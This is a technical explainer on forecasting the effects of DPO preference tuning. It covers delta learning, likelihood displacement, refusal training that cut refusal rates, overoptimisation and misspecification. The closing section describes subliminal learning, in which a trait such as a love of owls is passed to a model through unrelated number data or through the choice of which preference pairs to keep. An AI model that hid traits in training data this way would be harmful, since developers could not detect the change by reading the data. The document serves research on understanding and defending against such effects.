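In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that training a good model on pairs of poor responses often makes it better, whereas it would get worse if training pulled it towards the chosen responses. They hypothesise that DPO learns from the difference in quality within a pair, which they call the delta, so a model can improve even when both responses are worse than its own.

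Researchers removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct originally averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct originally averaged 57.8, and scored 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

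Next they tried a countable property, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 such sections per response before training.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

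A forecaster who compared the chosen responses with the model's own would have expected fewer sections after training, but DPO produced more. Comparing the chosen responses with the rejected ones would have suggested an increase, but the forecaster would hardly have expected the model to turn nearly every word into a heading.

In a third experiment, DPO trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, even though no chosen response was better than what it could already write. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small but in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

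The largest test started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT. The original Tülu 3 recipe used responses from large models and about $10,000 worth of judgments from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When GPT-4o later judged the new pairs, it preferred the 3B model's response 80.5% of the time. The same method also matched the original preference data when tuning started from OLMo 2 7B.

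On average, Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the model it helped to train (57.5 against 57.2), but the individual benchmarks give a range of three-way comparisons:

| Benchmark | Rejected source | Chosen source | Model before DPO | Model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
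| DROP (reading comprehension) | 14.1 | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 83.0 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

The scores on DROP have the same pattern as the 4, 2 and 8 in the safety example. The chosen source was far worse than the model, but the model didn't get worse. On IFEval, the model's score rose by over 7 points even though the chosen source was 7 points below the model. On MATH, by contrast, Qwen was stronger than the model, so the gain there could come from ordinary learning from a better source. On HumanEval, the chosen source was better than both the rejected source and the model, but the model's score still fell slightly.

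Very weak data helped less. When the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored 11.4 points below the model on average, and the rejected responses came from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the model gained only 2.1 points. Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with rejected responses from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, and all of these responses were far better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues suggest that training on these pairs taught the model to avoid good responses.

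### Why a difference can be right when both sources are wrong

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes by adding up weighted numbers. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher. The student and both teachers are each a list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one.

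With arrows of length 1, the average training step moves the student along

chosen teacher − rejected teacher.

Both teachers may point well away from the correct direction. But if the chosen one is closer to it, subtracting the other leaves an arrow that points partly the right way. The step helps when

(a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) − a₀ × (overlap of errors) > 0,

where a_c, a_r and a₀ are the cosines of the angles between the correct arrow and those of the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. The overlap measures how far the step would add to mistakes the student already makes.

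For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the first term is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors are random and there are 2,000 weights, the second term is typically about 0.013, positive or negative. Most such pairs therefore improve the student, although both teachers are less accurate. Training has to stop early enough, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors too.

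The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO leads to a similar result. It multiplies the starting model's probability for a response by

(probability under the chosen source / probability under the rejected source)^(1/β)

and rescales. Suppose that the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the chosen source 60% and the rejected source 40%. At β = 1, the weight of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.2 and that of a wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.13, so the tuned model is right 90% of the time.

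Pan and colleagues draw a different lesson from the formula, that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. They point out that the formula returns exactly the chosen source in the special case where the rejected responses come from the starting model and β is 1. With weaker rejected responses, the result can be better than the chosen source. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, while the Tülu model that learned from its responses reached 36.1.

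Pan and colleagues' experiments, which also started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT, still show that better chosen responses help. When the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only about 1 point. Geng and colleagues found that gains grew with the gap up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale and then levelled off, so Pan and colleagues' gaps may already have been large enough. The two teams disagree more about the quality of the chosen responses. In Geng and colleagues' average over 11 benchmarks, it mattered little once it reached the starting model's own level. AlpacaEval may be more sensitive to it than tests of mathematics or knowledge are.

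### Reconciling delta learning with the safety failure

The formula makes the drop in safety after tuning on HH-Harmless harder to explain. If Olmo refused 90% of harmful requests, the chosen source 20% and the rejected source 5%, the formula would predict that tuning raises Olmo's refusal rate to about 98% at β = 1. The drop must have come from something the formula leaves out.

One possible explanation is a lack of overlap between the data and the model's own responses. A weak model answers some reading questions correctly, so the pairs include correct answers like the stronger model's, more often as the chosen response. But HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and its responses may rarely resemble Olmo's refusals. If neither source produces a kind of response, the ratio in the formula is undefined for it, and the outcome depends on how the network generalises, as in the table with the warnings.

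Reading ability and safety also differ in how easily tuning can reduce them. Adopting the style of a 3-billion-parameter model can't by itself make a model read as badly, because the tuned model keeps most of its ability. Safety depends more on which response the model gives, and a model that refuses a harmful request is usually able to comply with it. If DPO makes answers of any kind more likely than refusals, safety falls immediately.

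A third possibility is that the errors overlapped, which would be unlikely if they were random, as the logistic regression theorem assumes. If the chosen responses in HH-Harmless are more engaging as well as less harmful, training rewards both properties. In a model that was already cautious, the increase in engagement could outweigh the gain in harmlessness. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

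The evidence for delta learning is stronger than the evidence for the safety reversal, which comes from one dataset and one model. Delta learning was tested with several starting models, two families of source models and controls with reversed labels. A forecaster should therefore normally expect tuning to move the model in the direction from the rejected responses to the chosen ones, but be less confident when the model's own responses are of a different kind from both.

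### Rankings that DPO rarely corrects

The starting model also affects how much DPO can change. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The accuracy of the implicit reward instead counts a pair as correct if the chosen response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began.

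Let c be the log of how many times likelier the rejected response is than the chosen one under the reference model. When training has made the two equally likely, the gap between their implicit rewards is exactly βc. The model therefore ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss has fallen to

−log σ(βc)

or below. The same reasoning shows how many judges must agree before even a perfectly trained model would reverse the order, which is a share of at least σ(βc). At β = 0.1 the requirements are:

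| c | Rejected response is likelier by a factor of | Loss needed | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.644 | 52% |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.007 | 99.3% |

Long texts can easily produce large values of c. If each token of the rejected response is about 10% more likely than the corresponding token of the chosen response, c passes 20 after about 200 tokens.

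Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss fell mostly because the gap widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. On another dataset, four finished chat models, including Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly, or 53–54% after a correction for length. Perfect training would typically have achieved over 90% without the correction.

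These models are old, and a response's length affects its probability regardless of quality. But the theorem applies to any model, so forecasters should not expect a tuned model to write the chosen response instead of the rejected one. Behaviour can still change a lot. For example, a refusal rate is a total over thousands of differently worded responses, so it can fall steeply while hardly any pairs change order.

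Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of a model's new responses that a judge prefers to another model's. Early in Pythia's training, the two rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference model it started from, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. So a better fit to the pairs is evidence of better responses only while the model stays close to the reference model.

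### Pairs from the model itself

The three-way comparison is much simpler with on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the model being trained. If the model's responses average 8 for safety and a judge prefers one that scores 9 to one that scores 7, the chosen response is better than both the rejected one and the model's average. The pairs also cover the kinds of response the model tends to give, so the formula's ratio is defined for those responses. With off-policy data, which come from other sources, none of this is guaranteed.

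Pan and colleagues prove that if the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model as it trains, DPO with a small β is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and within about a point of each other on four other benchmarks. In this particular setup, a forecaster can treat the chosen responses as a preview of how the tuned model will respond.

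Adding a little on-policy data to an off-policy dataset can help. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With good chosen responses, the truthfulness score was about 2 points lower at either share than with no on-policy data.

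*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, compares the two kinds of data more directly. EuroLLM 9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. When trained on responses from another model, aya 3B, it gained at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often stayed flat or got slightly worse. The study attributes the difference to the source of the responses, not their quality. That is hard to establish from this comparison alone, because aya 3B is a third the size of EuroLLM 9B.

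Off-policy data can work, since the Tülu model gained 6 points from Qwen responses. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.4 points from pairs in which the chosen responses were its own, but it had already been through full post-training and probably had less left to gain. The safety results favour on-policy data more strongly. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, repeated rounds of new responses and labels raised the share of safe answers well above what DPO on the original dataset had achieved.

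On-policy data go out of date as the model changes, so developers often work in rounds. Kim and colleagues improved the chosen responses twice, each time sampling from the latest model and keeping the response a reward model scored highest. Each round beat the one before in about 52% of comparisons, and the second beat ordinary DPO in 58.6%. The order of the data may also matter. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that researchers seldom train on on-policy data first and off-policy data second, probably because the run then ends on the unfamiliar responses that on-policy sampling is meant to avoid.

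### What to check in the starting model

The first step is to sample the starting model's responses to prompts from the dataset and score them, along with the chosen and rejected responses, for every property on the feature list. A few thousand prompts are enough for broad properties, but rare kinds of prompt need separate samples. If the chosen responses score 4 on a property and the rejected ones score 2, there is reason to doubt the direction of the forecast when the starting model scores 8, but not when it scores 3.

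When the two comparisons conflict, the forecaster should read the responses and ask whether the model's own differ from the chosen ones in degree or in kind. If they differ in degree, such as three headings versus six, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses is probably the better guide. If they differ in kind, such as a refusal versus a mildly harmful answer, it helps to count how often responses like the model's own appear on each side of the pairs. If they appear regularly and more often on the chosen side, the behaviour should become more common. If they hardly appear at all, the forecaster can't tell from the data whether the behaviour will become more or less common, and the forecast should include both outcomes.

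The samples also show how common each behaviour is before training, which limits how much its rate can change. If a model refuses 2% of requests, its refusal rate can't fall by more than 2 percentage points, however strongly the data count against refusals.

DPO already requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the reference model, so obtaining them adds little work. They can be used to calculate c for each pair, and from it how much agreement among judges would be needed to reverse the order of the two responses. The probability per token of the dataset's responses is also worth comparing with that of the model's own samples. If the dataset's responses are much less likely, they differ greatly from what the model writes, and any forecast about its usual responses depends more on generalisation.

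Developers who test the models that wrote the responses, as Blank and colleagues did, should run the same tests on the starting model. It is a warning sign if both of those models are far better than the starting model, as the failures with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen show. It is also a warning sign if the model that wrote the chosen responses is far less safe than the starting model, even if the model that wrote the rejected ones is worse still.

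Finally, forecasters should compare a forecast that covers many values with one that predicts only whether refusals will rise or fall. If the broader forecast does no better on past training runs, they have evidence about refusals but not about the other values.

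## Allowing for what the DPO loss does to probabilities

A forecaster who reads the dataset correctly and allows for the starting model can still be wrong about the result. The reweighting formula describes the best possible model for a given reward, but training doesn't calculate that model. It takes many small steps, each lowering the DPO loss a little on a batch of pairs, and very different changes in the probabilities of individual responses can produce the same fall in the loss.

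### What a training step does

Call the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's the margin of a pair. For a single pair, gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−margin) × ( ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ),

where ∇ log π(y) is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. Each step therefore pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal force.

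The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight. Before training, every margin is zero, so every weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.25 when the margin reaches ln 3 and to 0.1 at ln 9. A pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by ln 3 has a weight of 0.75. These weights let training find the right reward gap when judges disagree. If 75% of judges prefer A to B, then at a gap of ln 3 the labels for A have a total weight of 0.75 × 0.25 and the labels for B have a total weight of 0.25 × 0.75, so their opposing effects on the gap cancel.

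A small β delays this balance. At β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must grow 59,000-fold before the weight drops to 0.25.

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10. The margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127. If the chosen response's log-probability instead falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 30, the margin and the loss are the same, but the chosen response has become 22,000 times less likely instead of 22,000 times more likely.

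Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They point out that after pretraining or SFT, the chosen and rejected responses are both far more probable than meaningless text, so forgetting during training tends to lower both probabilities. Once the margin is large, the weight is close to zero and the loss does almost nothing to restore the lost probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout.

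### When the chosen response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen responses' probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the preferred token's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

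| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Before | Lowest point | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

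The probability went to variants of the preferred token when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens that meant the opposite of both.

This happens because of the last step of the network's calculation. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own list. To score a token, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. To favour one token over another, training moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their lists. Whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out of that difference.

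Suppose each list has only one number, which measures agreement: 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Favouring "No" over "Never" means moving the hidden embedding in the direction −2 − (−3) = +1, towards agreement. Moving it by one unit raises the score of "Yes" by 2 and lowers the scores of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 3. Starting probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.14 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "Never" become 0.10, 0.90 and less than 0.001. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", in line with the label, but the most likely answer is now "Yes".

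For longer responses, the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response to get a total S₊, do the same for the rejected response to get S₋, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊.

A higher score means a greater risk of displacement. The score is zero if the two totals are identical and negative if they are unrelated. It is positive if the rejected response's total points in the same direction as the preferred response's and is larger, which often happens when the rejected response is longer. A developer can calculate the score before training, with one pass of the starting model over the dataset.

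To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In all three models, groups with higher scores always lost more probability on their chosen responses, and the lowest-scoring groups gained some. Two other similarity measures, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

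### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat an answer, and a reward model broke ties. Because the data were on-policy and labelled this way, anyone forecasting from the pairs would have expected more refusals. But on the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

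For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, as with "No" and "Never". Training on these pairs alone lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset, even though the feature comparison from the earlier sections gives such pairs a score of zero for refusals. Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal had a similar effect. Displacement could also have contributed to Olmo's loss of safety on HH-Harmless, if many of the pairs in that dataset contain two cautious responses.

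Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. A developer who wants to protect some behaviour should therefore check the scores of pairs in which both responses show it, and consider replacing one of the responses with a clear failure.

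### Other explanations and remedies

Displacement can happen even when nothing has gone wrong. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average of log(π/π₀) over samples from π₀ is minus a KL divergence, so it is zero if the model hasn't changed and negative otherwise. In the three-response example at the start, with β = 1, this average is −0.27, although tuning goes exactly as intended. In the paper's experiments, win rates at first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and dropped only after the probability of those responses had fallen past a certain point.

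Won and colleagues explain displacement by how widely the desired change is spread across responses. To measure this, they divide the target model's probability for each response by the reference model's and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the resulting distribution covers many responses, as it would when there are many good ways to answer, training spreads probability out and each chosen response gets less. They find that instruction-following datasets usually involve this kind of spread-out change, and that learning it goes with better instruction following, while learning a more concentrated change helps models answer factual questions. Kim and colleagues suggest the spillover to similar responses, described earlier, as another possible cause of displacement.

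These accounts are compatible. In general instruction tuning, most of the displaced probability likely goes to other good answers, and Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be harmless there. The danger is greatest when there are only two kinds of answer, such as refusing and complying, and both answers in most pairs are of the same kind.

Guo and colleagues address this by changing the loss. They show that the DPO loss is equivalent to the sum of two terms. One raises or lowers the probability of each rated response according to how often it wins, and the other, which doesn't involve the labels, keeps the model near the reference. Ordinary DPO calculates the second term only on the rated responses, which is why it can't keep their total probability fixed. Calculating it over every possible response would be impossible, so their method, PRO, treats all the unrated ones as a single "hyper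 response" whose probability is 1 minus the rated ones' total.

At PRO's optimum, the ratio of new to old probability is the same for every unrated response, higher for a response that usually wins and lower for one that usually loses. The average of these ratios, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, must be 1. If a prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, the chosen one has the highest ratio, so it must become more likely. The same constraint determines the probability of response C in the earlier example, but only by assuming, without any preference data on C, that unrated responses should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. The result also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities.

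*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance, and *ACPO* (2026) uses asymmetric constraints to counter displacement in models that process images as well as text. A forecast made for ordinary DPO may not apply to a run that uses either paper's loss, even on the same pairs.

### How far training can go

A forecast also has to include the size of the changes. If nine judges out of ten prefer one response, the best-fitting reward gap is ln 9, about 2.20. The odds of the preferred response over the other then grow by a factor of 9 at β = 1, and by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, at β = 0.1. If all ten judges agree, no finite gap fits best (see the second section), and the odds keep growing whatever β is. In that case β, which is meant to keep the model near the reference, only affects how fast the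 model moves away from it.

Azar and colleagues made this argument against DPO in 2023. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies it to ordinary datasets, where every pair has only one label and so looks unanimous. In principle, a separate reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

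( log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β) )².

Each log-ratio is log(π/π₀). This loss has a finite target even when the labels are unanimous, and when they are mixed, the target shrinks in proportion to the majority's lead. At β = 0.1 the two losses lead to very different results:

| Share of judges who prefer the response | Growth in its odds under DPO | Growth in its odds under IPO |
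|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×1 | ×1 |
| 75% | ×59,000 | ×12 |
| 90% | ×3.5 billion | ×55 |
| 100% | no limit | ×148 |

According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an artificial experiment with a few possible responses confirmed that DPO can overfit where IPO does not. But IPO doesn't solve the other problems. Song and colleagues prove that when some responses never appear in a pair, a model can minimise the IPO loss and still be arbitrarily far from the reference model. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the best model under IPO depends on how developers sample the responses that judges compare.

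In a real network, the pairs share parameters, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's effect. The odds therefore don't grow indefinitely, but how far they grow depends on the number of steps and the learning rate as well as on the data.

### Performance that peaks and then declines

More training on a correct label can make the model worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second one on its labels. Too much optimisation against the second model lowered the score from the first. Rafailov and colleagues found much the same pattern in DPO in 2024, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

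They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose as the models moved away from the reference and then fell. A curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well:

quality = d × (a − b log d), where d = √(KL distance from the reference model).

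Quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, so a forecaster has to measure them before using the curve to predict where the peak will be.

When β was small, most runs did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and got worse after that. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the fact that many models fit the pairs equally well, and some of those models give high probability to responses outside the data. Larger models declined less, and the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

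In their runs, response length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more in the runs that stayed closest to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to move relies on simple properties. If so, a brief or tightly restrained run should change length and formatting sooner than subtler qualities. A penalty on length changed where performance declined but did not prevent the decline.

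*Olmo 3* reports that the number of training pairs at which scores peak depends on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the model had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data hurt or didn't help. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not levelled off by then. The team therefore tuned the size of the dataset along with the learning rate, and picked the combination that did best on its development tests. A forecast that chat quality will improve, with no dataset size given, could be right at 80,000 pairs and wrong at 250,000.

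*GroupDPO* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It trains the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B with a variant of DPO that compares responses in groups of eight. At β = 2 without an SFT term, the average score on six mathematics tests was 38.2 after 200 steps and zero after 1,139. With the term, it was 50.6 after 500 steps and 46.5 at the end. At β = 10 it fell only from 51.2 to 50.4, which may be noise, since at β = 15 the average moved by 1.5 points in the last 39 steps. The same pairs therefore produced either a useful model or one that scored zero, depending on whether the loss included an SFT term and when training stopped.

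### When the network cannot represent the reward

As the first section explained, DPO can miss the encoded reward even with unlimited data if the network cannot represent it. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. The reward that DPO settles on instead, as Gopalan and colleagues prove, is the one within the network's reach that minimises

the sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × KL( true preference probability, predicted preference probability ).

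When the network can represent the true reward, every term can be zero at once, so the numbers of comparisons don't matter. Otherwise, these numbers act as weights on the terms.

Their one-parameter example, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, shows how strongly the result can depend on these weights. The parameter θ makes the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1. Suppose the other two kinds of pair are equally common and β is 1. Minimising the sum then gives these results:

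| Share of pairs that compare the middle response with the worst | Probability of the best response | Probability of the middle response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 2.17 |
| 65% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.91 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.85 |

Above about 65%, tuning reverses the true order of the two better responses and makes the model worse. This is worse than displacement, in which the chosen response still becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. RLHF with an accurate reward model would never lower the average reward in this way, because it scores the model's own responses instead of fitting the preference pairs.

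So duplicating pairs, or adding more pairs of a common kind, can change a forecast even if the new pairs contain no new information about the reward. This could also help explain why adding coding prompts to Olmo's data lowered its coding scores, though the Olmo team did not test this explanation.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response when computing the loss. This number can account for the part of the true reward that the network can't represent. A penalty keeps the numbers from accounting for anything that should change the model instead, and developers discard them after training.

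They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. In some subjects, DPO lowered accuracy and AuxDPO didn't. On history questions, for example, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gains suggest that misspecification matters in full-size models, but they don't prove it, because the extra numbers could also help by absorbing noise in the labels.

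### Why the loss is a poor guide to win rate

Developers can watch the DPO loss during training, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better responses. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give two reasons. First, the loss can fall while the model shifts probability to bad responses that nobody rated, as with response C. Second, the loss measures how accurately the implicit reward predicts labels, not how often the model's responses win. Drawing new pairs from the model throughout training would remove the first problem but not the second.

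Suppose a reference model gives a good and a bad response equally often, and judges prefer the good one 60% of the time. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the tuned model gives the good response 60% of the time. On pairs with one response of each kind, the loss is then 0.67. A model that gives the good response 95% of the time has a loss of 1.23 on those pairs, because its implicit reward greatly overstates how often judges prefer the good response. Yet it beats the reference model in 54.5% of comparisons, while the model with the lower loss wins only 51%.

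Across the Reddit summary runs, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. IPO seemed to be a partial exception, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Chen and colleagues also found that win rate can fall while the fit to the pairs improves.

Zhang and Ranganath also compared actual win rates with theoretical predictions. They relabelled two datasets with a model that then served as the judge, so they knew the true preferences. On one of them, OpenAssistant, models trained with DPO won about as often as predicted when β was large, but much less often than predicted when it was small. The reweighting formula is therefore most reliable for mild tunes, where β is large. For stronger tunes, it gives something closer to an upper limit, and we can only learn how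 much of the predicted gain the model achieved by judging new responses.

### Settings that a forecast must state

Two runs on the same pairs can end very differently, so a forecast means little unless it specifies the training settings. The most obvious setting is β, but its value can't be interpreted without the exact form of the loss. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, reports a β of 0.5 and sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, as the original DPO loss does. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows the OLMo recipe for one of its models and uses a β of 5, but divides each log-ratio by the response's length. This is equivalent to a β of 0.01 in the original loss for responses of 500 tokens, and 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens, so the run with the larger reported β restrains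 the model much less, especially on long responses.

With a β equivalent to 0.01, a 20-point gap between the log-ratios gives a margin of only 0.2, and the pair's weight is still 0.45. The pushes hardly weaken, so the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the model moves. Papers also define β differently. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, a larger β means a weaker penalty.

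A forecast also has to account for the learning rate. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares several preference losses on a recipe based on Olmo 3's. With one of them, SimPO, the model learned nothing at a learning rate of 0.000001, the value SimPO's inventors had used, so the comparison used twice that rate. Even a perfect reading of the data would have led to a wrong forecast for the run at the lower rate, because the model did not change.

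The forecast should also give the reference model, the number of pairs and passes through them, the batch size, and any SFT term or other addition to the loss. It should include the mixture of pairs, because of misspecification, and any filtering or shortening of long responses, because this changes the text that the model learns from. It should make separate predictions for several points in the run, since AlpacaEval scores may peak long before mathematics scores do.

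Finally, the forecast has to be for a specific checkpoint, or saved version of the model. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) trained its DPO models for three passes over about 1,000 pairs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing by win rate instead. The two rules can select different checkpoints from the same run, so a forecast that is correct for one may be wrong for the other.

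## Looking for effects that the text of the pairs does not show

Even a forecaster who accounts for the starting model and the training settings can miss changes that nobody would expect from reading the pairs. Sometimes thousands of pairs on unrelated subjects each favour a trait very slightly, and the model acquires the trait even though no pair mentions it. Pairs chosen to reward one value can also change how the model acts on other values.

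### How a trait can hide in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues drew attention to hidden traits with an experiment on what they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate training data by continuing lists of random-looking numbers. Then they used SFT to train a copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than before.

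In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) produced similar effects with DPO only by choosing which pairs to keep from an ordinary preference dataset. They released the paper in February and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference.

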